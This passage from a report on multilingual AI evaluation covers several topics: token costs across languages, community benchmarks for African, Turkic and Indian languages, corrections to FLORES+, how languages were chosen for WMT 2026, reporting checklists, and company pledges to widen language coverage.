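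Extra tokens also make answers slower and reduce how much text a model can handle at once. At a ratio of 6.8, a model that can take in 200 pages of English can take in only about 29 pages of the same text in Amharic. An investor in Indian AI companies told Rest of World that a tutoring program could run out of room for a student's earlier mistakes and explanations. The article reports no test of this prediction.

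*Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, a 2023 analysis of commercial language models, found that speakers of many languages paid more and got poorer results, often in regions where people could least afford the service. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that accuracy in 16 African languages was lower when words took more tokens. This doesn't show that splitting words causes the errors, since a shortage of training text could cause both the splitting and the errors. The accuracy gap was smaller for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but this usually takes extra tokens, so users may be paying for some of the improvement.

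Developers could reduce the gap. Camara found that a token list built from Portuguese text lowered the cost below that of every global tokenizer tested for 11 of 13 Latin-alphabet languages. For Guarani and Quechua, the saving was about 24%. Arnett et al. (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, found that a bigger list doesn't help by itself, but that choosing a suitable size for each language and allowing tokens to span several words both do. A benchmark that reports only accuracy gives developers no reason to make these changes.

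### When a missing test may not matter

Many users can avoid these problems by writing in English, and chatbot users are probably more likely than other people to speak it. A Swedish company that doesn't want to pay 50% more can send its prompts in English. The harm is therefore smaller than a count of untested languages suggests, and it falls mostly on people who can't write in English, such as a Pashto speaker who knows no English and is looking for a doctor.

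Progress on well-resourced languages can also help others. Asturian, a minority language of Spain, has few speakers and isn't in Common Crawl, but IT之家 reports that its Latin alphabet and its similarity to languages such as Italian keep its token count down. Amharic can't benefit in the same way because it has its own script. Some models also do well outside the usual test languages, as Aya-101 did in two of Choenni and colleagues' three tests.

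A missing test doesn't prove that a service is poor, since a model may translate an untested language well. For many languages, though, there is hardly any service to test. *Africa’s AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) cites research that examined six language models and classed 98% of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages as unsupported. Speakers of those languages might gain more from a project to collect text than from a new benchmark.

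But developers would still need a sound test to tell whether the new text had helped. A faulty test can make a better system look worse, as FLORES+ did for Jinghpaw dialogue.

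## What has been done to widen evaluation, and has it worked?

Researchers have written new benchmarks, extended old ones, added languages to competitions and collected pledges from companies. These efforts have given many languages their first public test data. There is much less evidence that they have changed which tests developers run or how well systems serve speakers of those languages.

### Benchmarks for African and Turkic languages

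Community benchmarks need a lot of labour. For MasakhaNER (2021), a paper with 61 authors, native speakers marked the names of people, places and organisations in news articles in ten African languages. TUMLU (2025) collects school exam questions in eight Turkic languages, including Kazakh, Tatar and Uyghur. AfroBench (2025) combines 22 existing datasets that together cover 64 African languages.

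IrokoBench, by David Adelani, Jessica Ojo and colleagues, tests models in African languages on school mathematics problems, exam questions, and pairs of sentences where the model must judge whether one follows from the other. Models scored far lower in the African languages than in English or French. Some larger models did better when the researchers first machine-translated the questions into English, which suggests that these models had the necessary knowledge but understood the African languages poorly.

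Kreutzer and colleagues list AfriMGSM, the mathematics part of IrokoBench, as 250 problems that people translated into 16 languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues nevertheless count IrokoBench among the datasets written in the languages they test. A translated test can be contaminated if models saw the original questions in training. Uppadhyay's team checked seven recent models for signs that they had memorised AfriMGSM and flagged 21% of the model-language combinations. In a separate quiz, models had to pick out the original wording of a question from slightly altered versions. They recognised 45.7% of the English questions and 15.3% of the others, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The 15.3% result doesn't rule out contamination of the African-language questions, since this check also depends on how well a model writes in those languages.

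The 2026 audit found that developers hardly use these benchmarks. Most releases report results on few multilingual datasets of any kind, so 93% of the possible combinations of model and dataset have no reported result. The benchmarks have been more useful to outside researchers, who can test a model without its developer's cooperation.

Some community benchmarks may have avoided contamination because developers neglected them. Uppadhyay and colleagues found the most contamination in old, well-known tests and none in MILU, a recent test for Indian languages that developers rarely report. This protection would probably fade if developers adopted the community benchmarks. Encrypting the test items, one of the safeguards researchers have proposed, would make leaks less likely.

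### Adding languages to shared test sets

The Open Language Data Initiative (OLDI), a group of researchers, maintains FLORES+ and OLDI-Seed, a set of about 6,000 Wikipedia sentences translated for training. Participants in its shared task at WMT contribute data instead of translation systems. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) describes the eight accepted submissions.

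| Language | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 123 languages | SMOL, a new training collection |
| Ladin (two varieties) | New FLORES+ translations |
| Romansh (six varieties) | New translations of WMT24++, a test set run by Google |
| Southern Uzbek | New translation of one part of FLORES+ |
| Norwegian Bokmål | Corrected FLORES+, and a new version closer to spoken dialects |
| Standard Moroccan Tamazight | Corrected FLORES+ and OLDI-Seed |
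| Kyrgyz | New OLDI-Seed translation |
| French | New OLDI-Seed translation |

Ten language varieties gained a new test set this way, and eight of them are Ladin or Romansh, both spoken in the Alps. The task covers the languages whose speakers or researchers volunteer. Contributors who did not submit papers added a wider range of languages to FLORES+ that year, including Chuvash, Dargwa, Nko, Bodo and Sindhi.

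FLORES+ translators may not use or even consult machine translation. The organisers ask for qualified native speakers and encourage a second one to check the work. Not every submission had that check; one linguist translated the whole Southern Uzbek set.

The older data needed many corrections. The Norwegian team changed two-thirds of the FLORES+ sentences, removing grammatical mistakes, English-sounding phrases and word-for-word translations. The Tamazight team corrected 36% of the FLORES+ sentences and 40% of those in OLDI-Seed. Norwegian has far more resources than Jinghpaw, so the faults in FLORES+ extend beyond the most neglected languages.

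Correcting the FLORES+ references lowered scores in Norwegian, probably because systems tend to produce the same literal phrasing that the corrections removed. Corrections raised scores in Tamazight, presumably because correct translations were no longer compared with misspelled or mistranslated references. Developers therefore can't adjust old FLORES+ scores by a fixed amount to allow for errors in the references.

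Training data has also spread to new languages faster than tests have. The SMOL team trained Google's Gemini further on its collection, which covers 123 languages, but could measure the effect in only 80 of them because the rest, about a third, had no evaluation data.

Other researchers have begun to use the new data. Dale and colleagues report that earlier contributions had already been used in larger benchmarks and in projects that add languages to existing models. Signoroni and Rychly (2026) used FLORES+ and OLDI-Seed to test small language models on translation between Italian and six languages of Italy, including Ligurian, Sicilian and Sardinian. The models struggled in both directions, and further training didn't improve them. The 2026 round added ten papers, according to the programme published by Machine Translate, including work on FLORES+ translations into Chakma, Savoyard and three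 languages of Mozambique.

### Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi at WMT

In 2026, Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi joined WMT's general translation task. Ladin has about 30,000 speakers, according to a France24 report (Pompei, 2026). In 2025, the places for low-resource languages went to Bhojpuri, which has tens of millions of speakers, and Maasai. Neither is on the 2026 list, so the number of speakers can't explain the choice.

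Organisation and money explain more of the choice of languages. WMT (2026) credits its partners with sponsoring the test translations and human evaluation, and many of those partners correspond to languages on the list.

| Language tested | Partner with an evident link to it |
|---|---|
| Ladin | Istitut Ladin Micurà de Rü |
| Ligurian | Council for Ligurian Linguistic Heritage |
| Icelandic | Árni Magnússon Institute for Icelandic Studies |
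| Estonian | Institute of the Estonian Language, University of Tartu |
| Czech | Charles University |
| Japanese | NTT, University of Tokyo |
| Chinese | Tencent |

Not every language matches a partner. The partners include no Sámi institution and no evident sponsor for Thai, Kazakh or Armenian. Large companies such as Google and Microsoft, or the translation firms on the list, may have paid for those. The University of Tartu has also worked on languages related to Estonian, including Northern Sámi.

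Individual researchers matter too. Samuel Frontull led the team that translated FLORES+ into Ladin in 2025. In 2026 he helped organise the general task and co-authored two system papers and another Ladin test set. Outside research, South Tyrol's Ladin education and culture department took part in two October conferences in Switzerland on how minority languages can use AI, according to UnserTirol24's *Übersetzungstool für Ladinisch* (2026). Languages without such an institute or an interested researcher have no comparable route into the competition, even if they have many more speakers.

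Earlier tests give some idea of how well systems handle the new languages. In 2025, Frontull's team tested four language models and a fine-tuned version of NLLB on the new Ladin sentences. Showing the models similar example translations helped, but translation into Ladin remained difficult. Signoroni and Rychly's results for Ligurian were similar, although larger models may do better.

Teams that entered every direction had few ways to check their methods on these languages beforehand. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam entry in all 23 directions. A language model produced eight successive translations of each text, each meant to improve on the last. An LLM judge then compared the versions in pairs and picked the one that won most often.

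The team tested this translation method on six languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Romanian and Russian. They compared the judge with human ratings only for translation from English into Chinese and Russian. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the judge scored 0.22 for Chinese and 0.31 for Russian, while the best trained metric scored 0.05 and 0.09. Because agreement differs this much between two well-supported languages, nobody can assume that the judge ranks Ladin translations well.

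Builders of automatic metrics had the same problem. *Pterodactyl* (2026), by Evelyn Garland and Carola Berger, presents a metric built on GPT-5.4. Garland and Berger also entered a variant that used a newer model for Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. They had tested their approach on only two language pairs with human ratings, and write that further studies are needed to determine whether one system suits all languages.

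In 2026 the WMT competition planned to have people rate nearly all submitted systems, instead of first using automatic metrics to drop the weakest. Filtering by metrics could have eliminated good systems in languages that metrics handle badly. The human ratings are also the standard for the metrics competition, so developers gain rated examples in three languages that previously had few or none.

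WMT's results are harder to compare. It planned to leave many pairs without a human reference translation. For the rest, it encouraged its translators to edit machine output, a practice OLDI forbids for FLORES+. WMT also uses the three languages only as targets, so it doesn't test how well systems translate from them.

### Centring tests on another language

A test can also start from a language other than English. CCEval, which Lianzhang Lou and colleagues published in 2023, consists of 2,500 sentences first written in Chinese and professionally translated into 11 other languages. Researchers can use it to test translation out of Chinese on original Chinese text, which FLORES doesn't include.

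CCEval is centred on Chinese instead of English. Of the 132 translation directions between its 12 languages, 22 include Chinese. In the other 110, the source and the reference are both translations from Chinese, so these directions have the same weakness as FLORES does for translation between Twi and Japanese. A system that translates through Chinese might gain an advantage there, as systems that translate through English may on FLORES.

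Removing the central language would require text originally written in every source language. For 12 languages, that means 12 collections, each translated into the other 11. At 2,500 sentences per collection, translators would have to produce 330,000 sentences, compared with 27,500 for CCEval. A single test set that mixed sentences from all 12 languages would need less translation. However, only one sentence in 12 would be original in any given source language, and for most of the test, both the source and the reference would still be translations from a third language.

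Some teams choose source languages that suit the speakers. The Romansh test was translated from German, which most Romansh speakers also know. For the first Ladin variety, the translators consulted German, Italian, Friulian and English versions of each sentence. The French OLDI-Seed was made so that speakers of France's regional languages can translate from French. Dale and colleagues describe English as a barrier for languages whose speakers use another common language, and these efforts lower that barrier.

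WMT's competitions for Arabic with Asian languages and for Chinese with Southeast Asian languages follow the same idea, and in 2026 they attracted 13 and five system papers respectively. The competition for languages of north-eastern India drew 22. It covers ten languages from four families, including Khasi, Mizo and the creole Nagamese, with Manipuri in two scripts. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) describes an entry adapted from a project that translated from Spanish into Indigenous languages of the Americas. For the Indian languages, the team gave the same system English sentences instead, which shows that a competition can add many languages and still use English as the source.

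### Rules for choosing and reporting languages

Researchers who can test only 20 languages can choose them to be as different as possible. A simple way is to start with one language and, using a table of grammatical features such as word order and the use of case endings, repeatedly add the language that differs most from those already chosen. This avoids a sample with several close relatives and gives a better idea of whether a method works for human language in general.

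Uppadhyay and colleagues show why counting languages isn't enough to measure coverage. The 219 languages in their study come from 29 families, but 38% are Indo-European, while the Austroasiatic and Tai-Kadai families have three languages each. The Ethiopic, Khmer and Burmese scripts also appear in only one to three benchmarks each, although tens of millions of people use each script.

WMT's general task has become more diverse by this measure. In 2023 its eight languages came from four families, and five were Indo-European. In 2026 its 20 languages come from ten families, and half are Indo-European. But Ladin and Ligurian added no family, because both are Romance languages. The list still has nothing from the Dravidian family of southern India or the Atlantic-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Yoruba. Under a rule that put diversity first, WMT would have added a language from one of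 those families before Ladin or Ligurian, even though a Ladin institute was ready to help. Such a rule would also be hard to apply to many of the world's languages, because linguists have not described them in enough detail to fill in the table of features.

Reporting rules apply after the languages are chosen. Kreutzer and colleagues, whose 2025 paper comes with a checklist for multilingual evaluation, make five recommendations:

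- Use prompts originally written in the language being tested, or measure the quality of the translations.
- Check whether a difference between models is statistically significant and large enough to matter.
- Report scores for each language and task alongside any average.
- Examine what kinds of errors the models make.
- Publish the exact prompts, code and model outputs.

They compared Aya Expanse 8B with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages, with GPT-4o as judge. On a scale from −1 to 1, Aya led by 0.49 on average, but the results varied widely by language. It lost by 0.21 in English and won by 0.93 in Hebrew. A handful of Hebrew prompts were enough to show a real difference between the models, but in Chinese even 300 were not. Most of the test sets they surveyed have fewer than 500 prompts per language.

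Averages can also change which model a buyer would choose. On a leaderboard for European languages, Mistral's Mixtral model ranked second overall among five leading models, but fourth on languages with fewer than ten million speakers. These languages, such as Danish, Finnish and Latvian, are much better supported than most of the world's languages, so the differences could be greater elsewhere.

The wording of the instructions can also change how models rank. Kreutzer and colleagues gave three models the same German exam questions with three versions of the instructions. Llama 3.1 8B ranked first with one version and last with another.

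It is too early to say whether the checklist has changed practice, since some of the model releases in the 2026 audit predate the checklist. Uppadhyay and colleagues propose a standard card on which every developer would list the datasets used for each language. Some research also still omits results for individual languages. The Amsterdam team's 2026 paper gives separate results for Chinese and Russian in one experiment but only an average over six languages in the other.

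### Pledges by companies and funders

Companies and governments have also promised to improve evaluation. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, made at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, include one called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". According to Uppadhyay and colleagues, it calls for AI systems to be effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". That phrase doesn't specify any languages, tests or deadline, so outsiders couldn't use it to judge whether a company had kept its promise. The audit gives no sign of an effect yet, but many of the models it covers were released before the summit.

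A second pledge, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a five-year goal of making AI tools usable, in speech and writing, for an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages today's models cover poorly. It lists 61 names, including the foundation's own. They include the model developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Sarvam, the OpenAI Foundation, public bodies such as UNICEF and Senegal's telecommunications ministry, and language technology groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat. Meta, which created FLORES, and Cohere, which makes the Aya models, are not on the list.

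The partners promise to work together within a year on shared data, benchmarks that track progress, usable tools and safe deployment, but they state only that they "intend to build a coalition". The text assigns no tasks or money to any partner, sets no penalty for missing the goal, and doesn't define how well a tool must work before a person counts as able to use it. Under a loose enough definition, today's chatbots would already serve many of the 3.4 billion.

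The commitment addresses the weakness that has held back the community benchmarks, since it calls on partners to "set benchmarks, and ensure model-makers use them". The companies on the list could start with existing benchmarks, by reporting results on AfroBench, IrokoBench or MILU when they release their next models. Doing so would be an early, easily checked sign that the pledge is having an effect. So far the pledge has produced a goal and a list of partners, and it promises progress reports as work reaches its milestones.

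Some individual languages show signs of progress that doesn't depend on global pledges. In October 2026 the Swiss trade magazine persoenlich.com reported in *Lia Rumantscha* that the open Swiss model Apertus had become considerably better at translating into Romansh. The organisation that represents Romansh speakers said its own translation system had contributed. The new Romansh test set had appeared a year earlier, but there is no evidence that it caused the improvement.

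### Many languages or valid tests

In most of these efforts, a team with a fixed budget must choose between translating one set of questions into many languages and covering a few languages with questions that fit local life. The test sets that Kreutzer and colleagues surveyed reflect this choice.

| Test set | Languages | Items per language | Origin of the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyWrite | 240 | About 155 | Machine translation |
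| FLORES-200 | 200 | About 1,000 | Human translation |
| MultiQ | 137 | 200 | Machine translation |
| NTREX-128 | 128 | About 2,000 | Human translation |
| XLSum | 45 | 500 to 11,000 | Collected in each language |
| MAFAND-MT | 21 | 1,000 | Collected in each language |
| Aya, human-annotated | 7 | 250 | Written in each language |
| SeaBench | 3 | 300 | Written in each language |

Translated tests are cheaper to make than original ones and easier to compare across languages. A team that writes original items needs speakers of every language who can invent questions, agree on the answers and check each other's work.

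XLSum partly avoids the choice because its builders collected news articles that already had summaries. This works only for languages with a suitable publisher, and it risks contamination because models may have trained on the same web pages. Earlier studies found signs of contamination in five of the seven models they checked on XLSum.

Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that researchers should accept some variation between languages so that tests reflect how people live. This is reasonable for questions about law, health or customs, which can be meaningless when translated, but less convincing for mathematics, where few questions depend on culture.

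The trade-off between breadth and validity also becomes less stark over time. FLORES+ kept its breadth while the Norwegian and Tamazight teams improved its validity one language at a time, and Ladin went from a translated test set to human evaluation at WMT within a year. Both improvements depended on people who knew the language well and had the time or funding to do the work.
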